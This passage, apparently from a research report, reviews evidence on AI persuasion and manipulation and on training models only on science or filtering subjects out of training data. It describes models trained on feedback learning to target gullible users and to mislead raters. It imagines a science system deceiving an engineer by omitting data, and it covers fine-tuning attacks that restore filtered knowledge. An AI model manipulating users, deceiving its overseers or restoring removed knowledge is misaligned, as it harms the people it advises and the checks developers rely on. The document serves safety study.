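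The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Having people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points. Letting the model mix all the techniques raised them most, by 23.7 points.

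Psychology therefore seems to help more with actions than with opinions, but information alone still achieved about two thirds of the best result. The actions were also easy, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The study provides little evidence about different kinds of actions, such as getting a scientist to skip a safety test.

### Knowing the individual

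Personal information seemed more important in earlier studies. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. In one, with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the recipient worked better than general ones. In the other, with 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human persuader without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so the figure doesn't measure the value of the information alone.

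Results since then have been mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more for charity than general ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than general ones, so general appeals may work better when a model's guesses about its reader are poor. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on the repeated conversations than on whether it had personal information about them, although that information did affect how they sought advice and what they shared.

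Hackenburg and colleagues' small figure for tailoring, 0.43 points, measures only the value of information supplied in advance, such as age, party and initial opinion. Models without that information could still read and respond to what the participant wrote. In the same study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Costello and colleagues found that a single message was enough, but their message answered the reasons each participant had just given. Responding to what people say may therefore matter more than having personal details about them beforehand.

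The clearest test of modelling a listener is a game by Moore and colleagues, in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose proposal A out of three. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, while the other player knows only some of the facts and initially prefers C. With all the facts, the player would choose B, but revealing two particular facts leads them to choose A. To win, the persuader has to reveal the right facts and withhold others, which requires knowing what the player knows and wants. In some games the researchers gave the persuader this information, and in others the persuader had to ask for it.

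The table shows how often human persuaders and OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, won against three kinds of opponent. The first was a program that responded only to relevant facts, the second was a person with assigned preferences, and the third was a person with their own preferences.

| Opponent | o3, has to ask | o3, told | Humans, have to ask | Humans, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
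| Person with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to ask for information. Against people, it won about half the time while asking hardly any questions. It gave them far more facts than the human persuaders did, and people often volunteered what they wanted. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without working out what they think or want. However, when people used their own preferences, o3's success rate rose from 43% to 94% when it had information about them. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, and the difference depends on which games the analysis leaves out, but the result supports the premise that information about a listener makes persuasion easier. Newer models may also be better than o3 at getting that information for themselves.

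Training can teach a model to look for people it can manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to win approval from simulated users. Some users asked for advice about a harmful habit and were pleased when the model encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs of gullibility, and encouraged their habit while giving everyone else sensible advice. Removing social knowledge should help most against this kind of manipulation, because it depends on telling people apart. However, the users were simulated, and their descriptions had been written to contain the hints.

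### How well manipulative techniques work

Most of these studies measured persuasion of any kind. Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically at manipulation, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in one condition, and in another gave it only the secret goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by giving up part of their bonus to support a cause.

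In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed more people's minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing views somewhat more than the other version, but didn't significantly increase the share who switched sides or invested their bonus. In health, only the version told to manipulate got more people to switch than the cards did.

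People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it vilified other groups or sowed doubt about their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Still, a model can evidently use many manipulative techniques with little effect.

CogManip tests a wider range of techniques, but on simulated people. Its 1,000 scenarios include requests for help with a purchase or a career decision. Each of 13 models plays an assistant with a hidden objective for four turns, while GPT-4o plays the user. A second copy of GPT-4o scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies and rates how well the user kept their independent judgement. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies. Making up facts and claiming false authority were rare, but each additional point on their scales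 went with some of the steepest losses of independent judgement. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were the strategies most consistently linked to such losses.

Both sides can find support here. Inventing a measurement or citing a non-existent authority takes knowledge of the subject, while emotional blackmail takes some knowledge of what people care about. However, the reactions of an AI playing a user are weak evidence of what would work on a real user. The comparison between models is more informative. Four of the five most capable models, among those with a general ability rating, had the highest manipulation scores, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower. Yue and colleagues suggest that its post-training or objectives may explain the difference. If so, a developer can reduce manipulation without restricting the model's knowledge.

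### Training that makes a model argue

Post-training can also make manipulation more likely, even when the training text is harmless. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 short arguments on uncontroversial topics, after removing 280 deliberately deceptive ones. They then had simulated users state an opinion and counted how often the model tried to talk them out of it without being told to.

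| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful claims | 0% | 4% |

Before the fine-tuning, the model answered a user who liked bottled juice by weighing the merits of bottled and fresh juice. Afterwards, it insisted that fresh juice was better. In one conversation, it argued that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary.

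The experiment covers only one small model, and it measures how inclined the model is to attempt persuasion, not whether it would succeed. But the training text consisted of people making a case rather than material about psychology, and scientists also make a case in papers, grant applications and replies to reviewers. Nobody seems to have tested whether scientific writing has the same effect. If it does, the text that developers want to keep could give a science-only system the habit of arguing for a conclusion.

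Dalmiere and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model's texts on 835 Americans. They had first fine-tuned the model on conspiracy texts, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments, from the same collection that Chang and colleagues used, made its texts more effective by 0.30 standard deviations, a fairly small difference. Then training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing. By contrast, the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear effect from fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, but did find one from selecting the most persuasive replies. The two studies used different models and training data, so their results don't show which method is better. Both show that a developer can make a small model more persuasive after pre-training.

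### What removing knowledge of people would change

The first premise is partly right. A model without knowledge of people should be worse at picking out vulnerable users, choosing the facts that will move a particular listener and getting people to act on what they already believe. But the evidence that facts change opinions is stronger than the evidence for tailoring arguments to the listener, because it comes from much larger experiments and from several methods whose results agree. Removing psychology textbooks, or all of behavioural science, as one proposal under *Rules on what a model may be trained on* would do, would still leave the model with facts that change opinions.

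If a developer filters out psychology, the model still knows about housing costs, crime rates and immigration, and could make a long factual case about them. A model trained only on science would lack most of those facts as well as the psychology. It should be much worse at political persuasion, but mainly because it knows little about politics. It would still have most of the facts it needs to argue about vaccines, nuclear power or climate change.

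The experiments don't show how well a model must understand people to make a good factual argument. It must at least know which facts support a conclusion, and it can learn that from science. It may also need to know what a listener already believes, what they will find hard to follow and when they are likely to object. If models get most of their persuasive power from this less visible knowledge of listeners, removing it would reduce that power more than the results for tailoring suggest. Testing this would take the pair of science models described earlier.

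### Misleading an expert

A science-only system would mostly talk to scientists and engineers about their own subjects, where it has the most facts. It could mislead them without knowing whether they are tired, ambitious or fond of praise. Suppose an engineer asks it to recommend an alloy for a turbine blade. It could list 40 correct measurements that favour one alloy and leave out the measurement showing that it cracks after a thousand hours at high temperature. It could also invent a measurement, present a disputed theory as settled or hide a false step in a long calculation.

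An expert has better defences than the people in these experiments. The engineer can repeat a measurement, check a calculation or ask a colleague, and will recognise some false claims at once. But checking 40 claims takes far longer than producing them, and omissions are harder to notice than errors. Knowing more about a topic also gave participants limited protection in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so AI's lead might be smaller among specialists.

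Planning such a deception takes some theory of mind. The system has to represent that the engineer hasn't seen the result about cracking and would reject the alloy if they had. The argument that modelling people is close to manipulating them applies here, and a system with no human model could not make that plan. Such a system could still mislead people, though. Training on engineers' ratings, for example, may favour reports that leave out bad news. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters on factual and programming questions.

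## Systems trained on one domain only

Removing a model's knowledge of people is worthwhile only if the model can still do science. Several AI programs already do scientific or mathematical work with almost no knowledge of people. Most of them learn from molecules, games or formal rules and have never processed ordinary language. Language models trained on scientific prose can address a much wider range of questions, but the best-known ones are small or several years old.

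### Learning from molecules, games and formal rules

AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds. AlphaFold compares a protein's amino acid order with those of related proteins from other species. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such clues to predict the position of each atom and estimate how accurate the prediction is. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained the program on shapes that laboratories had measured, and then on its own more confident predictions for other proteins. In a blind test, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

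People affect this data mainly by choosing which proteins to measure. Laboratories have favoured those that matter in medicine and those that crystallise easily. A very capable system might infer a little about human priorities from these choices, but it would learn nothing about how to win an argument.

Some protein models work much like chatbots. Meta's ESM-2 learned from tens of millions of protein sequences by filling in amino acids that the developers had hidden, just as some language models fill in missing words. It picked up a good deal about protein shapes without seeing any. So the method behind language models doesn't itself bring in knowledge of people. (Developers have also filtered the data of protein models to keep out dangerous biology, which *How removed knowledge returns, and attempts to prevent it* covers.)

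The board game Go allows a direct comparison between learning with and without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules and played against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report that it beat the 2016 version by 100 games to 0. They also trained a similar network on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it. In Go, modelling human players hindered performance beyond a certain point.

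Go is an unusually easy case because the rules are complete, the winner is always clear, and a computer can play as many practice games as needed. Mathematics shares some of these advantages, since a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a computer draw random figures and deduce what followed from them, which produced 100 million theorems with proofs. They trained a small language model only on these. A separate program deduced the logical consequences of each problem, and when it got stuck, the model suggested an extra point or line. The combined system, AlphaGeometry, solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier method solved 10.

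Each of these systems answers one kind of question, which somebody has to put in the right form first. They predict or prove things but don't necessarily find an explanation that a scientist could use elsewhere. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in *Nature*, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues. They gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, hoping that it would find the law. The model learned something, but it came up with a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. The experiment shows that a model can learn from clean physical data and still miss the simple rule behind it, though one failure doesn't show that such data can never yield a theory.

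### Learning from scientific prose

A system meant to work across science, as STEM AI is, would probably have to read text. SciBERT, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2019, was an early attempt at this. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained it from scratch on 1.14 million papers, 82% of them in biomedicine and the rest in computer science. It had about 110 million parameters, as many as the standard version of BERT, Google's general model, and learned from a similar amount of text, so comparing the two is a fairly good test of the effect of subject matter. SciBERT scored about two points out of 100 higher on average on scientific tasks, but these tasks consisted of labelling text, such as marking the names of chemicals or sorting citations by purpose. SciBERT couldn't hold a conversation or work through a problem.

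Meta's Galactica, from November 2022, is still the most ambitious language model trained almost entirely on science. Its training set contained 106 billion tokens, or short pieces of text (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). Most of it came from 48 million papers, and the rest included textbooks, code, chemical formulas, protein sequences and encyclopedias. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Google's general model PaLM scored 8.8% with more than four times as many parameters. It also beat two large general models, OPT and BLOOM, on a broad set of mostly non-scientific tasks.

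These results are probably the best evidence that a language model can learn to reason from scientific text. However, Google's Minerva did better at mathematics that same year, scoring 33.6% on MATH. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on mathematical text. Minerva was much larger than Galactica, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Minerva's lead came from PaLM's general training.

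Meta released Galactica publicly online and withdrew it after three days. Users had found that it wrote fluent scientific articles about things that were false or didn't exist, with invented references, sometimes under the names of real researchers. The computer scientist Michael Black warned of an era of "scientific deep fakes", because the text sounded authoritative even when it was wrong. Other language models of the time also made things up, but Galactica had learned the style experts use when writing for each other, which readers tend to trust. Nobody had trained it to persuade, so leaving out sales manuals and political speeches evidently doesn't prevent a model from producing convincing falsehoods, which would be the main worry with a system that advises scientists.

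Gupta (2026) describes a much smaller and stricter attempt, by a single independent researcher with two graphics processors. The model has 1.36 billion parameters and learned from the source files of papers in mathematics, computer science, theoretical physics and statistics on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work. Gupta reports a perplexity of about 4.2 on scientific text that the model had not seen. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next, and is calculated as

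perplexity = e^L,

where L is the average prediction error, here 1.438. A perplexity of 4.2 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. It had clearly learned what papers look like. Gupta did not test whether it could solve problems or write correct proofs, and it didn't follow instructions.

The project also shows how hard it is to limit a corpus to one domain. Gupta writes that pre-training used only scientific papers, but the list of training data also includes a large collection of mathematical web pages. Training started with abstracts, introductions and conclusions so that the model would become fluent before it was trained on dense formulas. Those sections are also the most persuasive parts of a paper. Gupta plans to turn the model into an assistant by adding questions and answers from online forums and UltraChat, a set of general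 conversations generated with ChatGPT. An assistant trained on this data would learn a good deal about how people talk and what they ask for.

The supply of text is another problem. Gupta uses a common rule of thumb for spending a fixed amount of computing power well, which is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter:

T ≈ 20P.

By this rule, Galactica's 106 billion tokens were enough for a model with about 5 billion parameters, and its largest version would have needed 2.4 trillion tokens. Meta partly made up the difference by training on the same text about four times. Developers of leading models now often use many more than 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the shortage worse. They could use a general model to write more scientific text, but this would be distillation, with the risk described earlier.

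### Adding fusion papers to a general model

A developer can train an existing general model further on one subject instead of starting from scratch. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) did this for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers crush a tiny capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. The researchers, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a general model with 49 billion parameters on about 1.3 million papers and reports, or 17 billion tokens. During training, they tracked its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

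The model's general science score fell as it processed more fusion text. Most of the drop came from questions that the model left unanswered, and the score recovered once the researchers fine-tuned it on broader material and it answered every question again. The drop therefore seems to be due more to the model answering fewer questions than to a loss of scientific knowledge.

The broader material was still largely technical. For the final version, called Prospero, the researchers used about a million worked questions and answers, 83% of them on mathematics and general science and the rest on fusion, plus some general chat instructions. Prospero did nearly 16% better on GPQA than the model they had started with. The recovery therefore gives little reason to think that a science model needs novels or forum arguments, but it doesn't rule this out, because the original model had already learned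 from general text.

On 250 questions written by fusion experts, the extra training raised the model's score from about 30 to about 40 out of 100. Three general models without this training scored much higher: 69 for Claude Sonnet 5, 66 for Inkling Small and 63 for GPT-5.4. Radha and colleagues recommend checking what existing models already know before paying for specialised training. Even the leading models were unreliable at calculation. The AI judges grading the answers found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model.

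Letting the model look up papers while it answers is cheaper. This raised the score of Gemma 4, a smaller general model, from 35 to about 49 but made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's score. A science-only model could fill gaps in its technical knowledge this way, as long as someone controls what it can look up.

### Models trained on text from before a certain date

Historians and economists sometimes want a language model that doesn't know how events turned out. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which this instruction left "a 52% gap to true ignorance". Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) takes this approach with Polish text from before 1918 and lists several similar projects, including one that made a separate English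 model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

These models come closest to testing a sealed corpus, in which developers try to exclude a whole class of knowledge from the start. Their training text still contains a lot about people, because old libraries are full of novels, sermons and court cases. Researchers can therefore use them to learn how much ability a restricted collection produces and how well the restriction keeps knowledge out, but not whether science is possible without models of people.

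The largest of them with public results is probably talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a modern twin on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computing power. The twin did better overall, but about half of its lead disappeared when the researchers removed questions that made no sense from the standpoint of 1930. The two models performed similarly at basic language understanding and arithmetic.

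*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares talkie with other models, including TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues trained on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on easy and hard school science questions, and on a test where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

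| Model | Parameters (billions) | Text up to | Easy science | Hard science | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

The date-limited models are weak for their size. For example, talkie needs 13 billion parameters to match or beat GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many. Much of this weakness has causes other than the missing subjects. Old books have to be scanned, and the software that turns the scans into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that training on such text was only 30% as efficient as training on versions people had typed out, and that simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The modern wording of tests also matters.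 When Luo and colleagues rewrote the everyday scenes in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models that had never encountered a digital computer could learn to program from a few examples. They gave the models 100 attempts at each Python problem. The models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. For instance, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. The results improved slowly with model size but were far below those of models trained on the web. A science-only model might have similar trouble with subjects its training data barely covers, although a few examples could help it get started.

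### How much later knowledge leaked in

Developers found it difficult to restrict training data by date, even though this is one of the easiest restrictions to apply because most documents carry a date. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that such information can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Newer scanning software made fewer errors but sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text.

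Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events, some from before each model's cutoff and some from after it. Under the more lenient of two scoring methods, no model recalled more than 0.9% of the later events. This sounds reassuring, but the models didn't remember much about the earlier events either. The chat version of talkie recalled 53.3% of them, and the best-leaking version of TypewriterLM, with 0.6% of later events, recalled 20.3%. A rough way to correct for poor memory is to divide the share of later events by the share of earlier ones:

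- talkie: 0.9 / 53.3 ≈ 1.7%
- TypewriterLM: 0.6 / 20.3 ≈ 3.0%

By this measure, TypewriterLM leaks more than talkie, even though its raw figure is lower. The numbers are small, and some of the apparent leaks may be good guesses, since each question described the event. Still, a weak model can pass a leakage test because it doesn't recall its training data, and a stronger model trained on the same data might fail.

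Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that had started before 1913. The library had catalogued these periodicals under the year of their first issue, so later volumes got through the filter. A filter that sorts documents by subject could fail in a similar way, for example by admitting everything in a physics journal, including the obituaries, letters and book reviews.

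They also warn that the model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which their test would not detect. Checking whether a model knows about an event is much easier than finding out whether its attitudes come from a later period. Knowledge of people is more like those attitudes than like a list of events, so a developer would find it harder to prove that a model had not absorbed any.

Post-training caused a different kind of leakage. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and reward the better ones, and used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the remaining faults. An earlier version trained this way answered in lists, like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They allowed only answers made from words in a historical source, apart from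 a few grammatical words, but they still used Claude to write the first set of matching questions. TypewriterLM was much worse than talkie at following instructions when trained on about 1,000 of these examples, but did about as well as talkie on most measures when trained on nearly 288,000. Developers of a science-only assistant would also have to choose between borrowing from a general model and doing a lot of extra work.

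### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has proposed using a date-limited model to test for general intelligence. The developer would train it on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. According to Zhang, Hassabis described the idea at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar with a model that Luo and colleagues list as GPT-1900, trained on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics books.

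This failure is very weak evidence about whether a restricted model can make discoveries, because GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on hard school science questions. A fair attempt would need a far more capable model, and there may not be enough old text to train one in the usual way. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Even a success would not settle whether science requires knowledge of people, since the text available in 1911 contains plenty of such knowledge.

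### Whether good science needs broad training

General models have had far more success in mathematics than systems trained only on science. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. No science-only system has produced a comparable result.

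The proof shows that broad training is sufficient when combined with enormous computing power, further training on reasoning, and guidance from a mathematician, but it doesn't show that broad training is necessary. Showing that would take a science-only model that had similar resources and failed, and nobody appears to have built one. Companies have a reason to train on everything because they sell assistants for everything, so their choice doesn't tell us much about what a system needs for mathematics alone.

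The general models' results may even support a narrower approach. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan told *Nature* that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, but had also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. A model trained only on mathematics would have access to those ideas too.

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained models on other text before training them to write formal proofs. General web text helped, but mathematical text helped more. This suggests that when a developer can do only a limited amount of training, most of it should be on the subject itself. The result doesn't show what happens with far larger models already trained on most of the available mathematics, where other text is most likely to help.

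Shah argues that a system can learn to reason more easily from people than from scratch. This point also applies less to a model trained on papers than to one that learns from scratch, because papers are full of human reasoning. However, papers usually present the finished argument and leave out failed attempts. A model might learn more about how to search for a proof from forum discussions, lecture notes and correspondence, where people say what they tried and why they gave up. Those documents also contain more about people, so the developer would have to decide how much social knowledge to accept in return for better examples of research.

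### The parts of a scientist's work that involve people

Even if a science-only system could match general models on well-defined problems, much of a scientist's work isn't well defined. If a colleague asks, "Why does the sensor keep failing?", the system has to work out which sensor the colleague means, what counts as failing, and what they have probably tried already. A general model can often guess these things, but a system without a model of people would have to be told them or ask a long series of questions. The Riemann proof also involved this kind of exchange. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so Claude had to make sense of that guidance.

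A system trained on one domain only would also have difficulty explaining its results, because a good explanation depends on a model of the reader. A proof that a computer can verify can be useless to a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true. The system could offer everyone one standard explanation, as a textbook does, but this would help some readers much less than others.

Scientists also have to judge what matters. Some of these judgements concern only the subject. For example, a system could learn from science alone that a measurement contradicting an established theory deserves attention. Other judgements concern people. Whether to work on malaria or baldness depends on how much suffering each causes, and whether a new method is worth publishing depends on what other researchers need.

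Reading the literature takes some knowledge of people too. Radha and colleagues point out that failed fusion experiments often go unreported, even though they may be the most informative. A reader who knows that scientists want to publish successes will allow for this. A system without knowledge of why people write papers might treat the published results as a representative sample of all experiments. It could learn a statistical correction without knowing the reason for it if someone gave it data on the unpublished experiments.

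A science-only system could still be very valuable. Predicting a protein's shape, checking a proof or searching for a better battery material requires little understanding of the person who asked, because someone can state the problem precisely and test the answer. The proposal is most convincing for these uses. For other work, human specialists could translate requests into a precise form. Before DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into formal language by hand.

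A general model could do the translation faster, but users would then be talking to a system that understands people and could mislead them about the scientific results as easily as any other chatbot. To keep the benefit of the restriction, a developer would have to limit what the general model can say, for instance by having it only turn requests into formal problems and letting users see the answers directly.

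## Removing one subject from a general training set

A developer who doubts that a model can learn enough from science alone can instead filter one subject out of a general training set. The model still learns to hold a conversation and follow instructions from the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the two most detailed tests, on dual-use biology, and Rathi and Radford ran the other, on medicine. Both provide only indirect evidence about filtering out knowledge of people.

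### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would still work after a developer published a model's weights. Earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Their forget domain was the background knowledge someone would need to misuse biology. They measured a model's knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions that are harmless but stand in for knowledge too dangerous to publish.

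The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which a general language model picked out from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program searches for these terms in each of the more than 400 million documents in the training set. About 91% of the documents contain fewer than two of the terms and stay in. The rest go to the second stage, a classifier, which is a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 examples to distinguish the forget domain from ordinary biology and other text. Unlike a keyword search, the classifier can take the rest of the document into account, so it can treat a laboratory manual differently from a news report about an outbreak that uses the same words. Because the classifier runs only on the flagged documents, it needed just 0.83% of the computing power used for training.

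The researchers used the classifier very little. They trained their models first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more instructive and specialised material, a phase developers call mid-training. They deleted everything the blocklist flagged from the web text, or 8.42% of documents, without using the classifier. For mid-training they compared two filters. The strong filter again deleted every document the blocklist flagged (9.36%), while the weak filter deleted only those the classifier also flagged (4.96%). The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged, which suggests that the blocklist presumably removed a lot of harmless web text too.

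All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a small part of their text twice to reach that total. A baseline model trained on the unfiltered data but was otherwise identical, so any difference in knowledge must come from the filter.

### What the filtered models knew

It is hard to measure what a model doesn't know, because it can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline only until it scored 50%. They therefore built two stricter tests. One leaves out questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In the other, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored below the baseline on the first test and no better than chance on the second.

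O'Brien and colleagues tested the retain domain using 53 subjects from MMLU, a broad exam that includes law, history and physics, and tests of reading and common sense. The weakly filtered model lost almost nothing and improved on some tests, while the strongly filtered one did slightly worse on MMLU. The researchers were surprised that deleting about a tenth of the data hurt performance so little, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

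That conclusion may be too generous, since standard exams cover only part of what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could change a model's behaviour in ways these exams miss. Their models were also weaker than other open models of the same size and had no training as assistants, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would make a model worse at, say, a long conversation with a researcher.

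O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors and added these versions to the mid-training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' exam scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess better, even though its content was wrong.

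### Further training and facts in the prompt

To see how easily someone could restore the knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned their models on the kind of papers the exam questions came from. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the baseline. The researchers compared this with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted text. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the baseline after a small amount of the same training. It also recovered much of its knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models recovered none that way.

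The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the question sets and papers behind WMDP, which also covers other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to put together. A developer who removed knowledge of people couldn't rely on training text being scarce, because novels and forum threads are easy to find. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, have since made removed medical knowledge harder to restore than filtering alone does. *How removed knowledge returns, and attempts to prevent it* covers this and other work on durability.

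Supplying the missing facts took much less effort than retraining. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the baseline when the abstract was in the prompt. The filter had removed facts about the subject, but the models had still learned from the remaining text how to read and draw conclusions, and those skills worked on biology too.

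Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination held against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues consider this somewhat less worrying because a person who can find the right paper could also just read it. Since a filtered model can still use text it is given, a company that runs the model on its own servers could give only trusted users access to a database on the removed subject.

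### The trade-off between precision and recall

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. It removes documents it should keep, and it keeps documents it should remove. Precision is the share of removed documents that really belong to the forget domain. Recall is the share of the forget domain that the filter removes:

precision = correctly removed / all removed

recall = correctly removed / all that belong to the forget domain

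Researchers often combine the two in a single number, the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents includes 100 on medicine and 600 on biology. The classifier gives each document a probability of being medical, and the filter removes those above a threshold the developer chooses. A cautious filter has a high threshold, so it removes fewer documents than an aggressive filter with a low one. The table shows invented results for both.

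| | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 80 | 500 |
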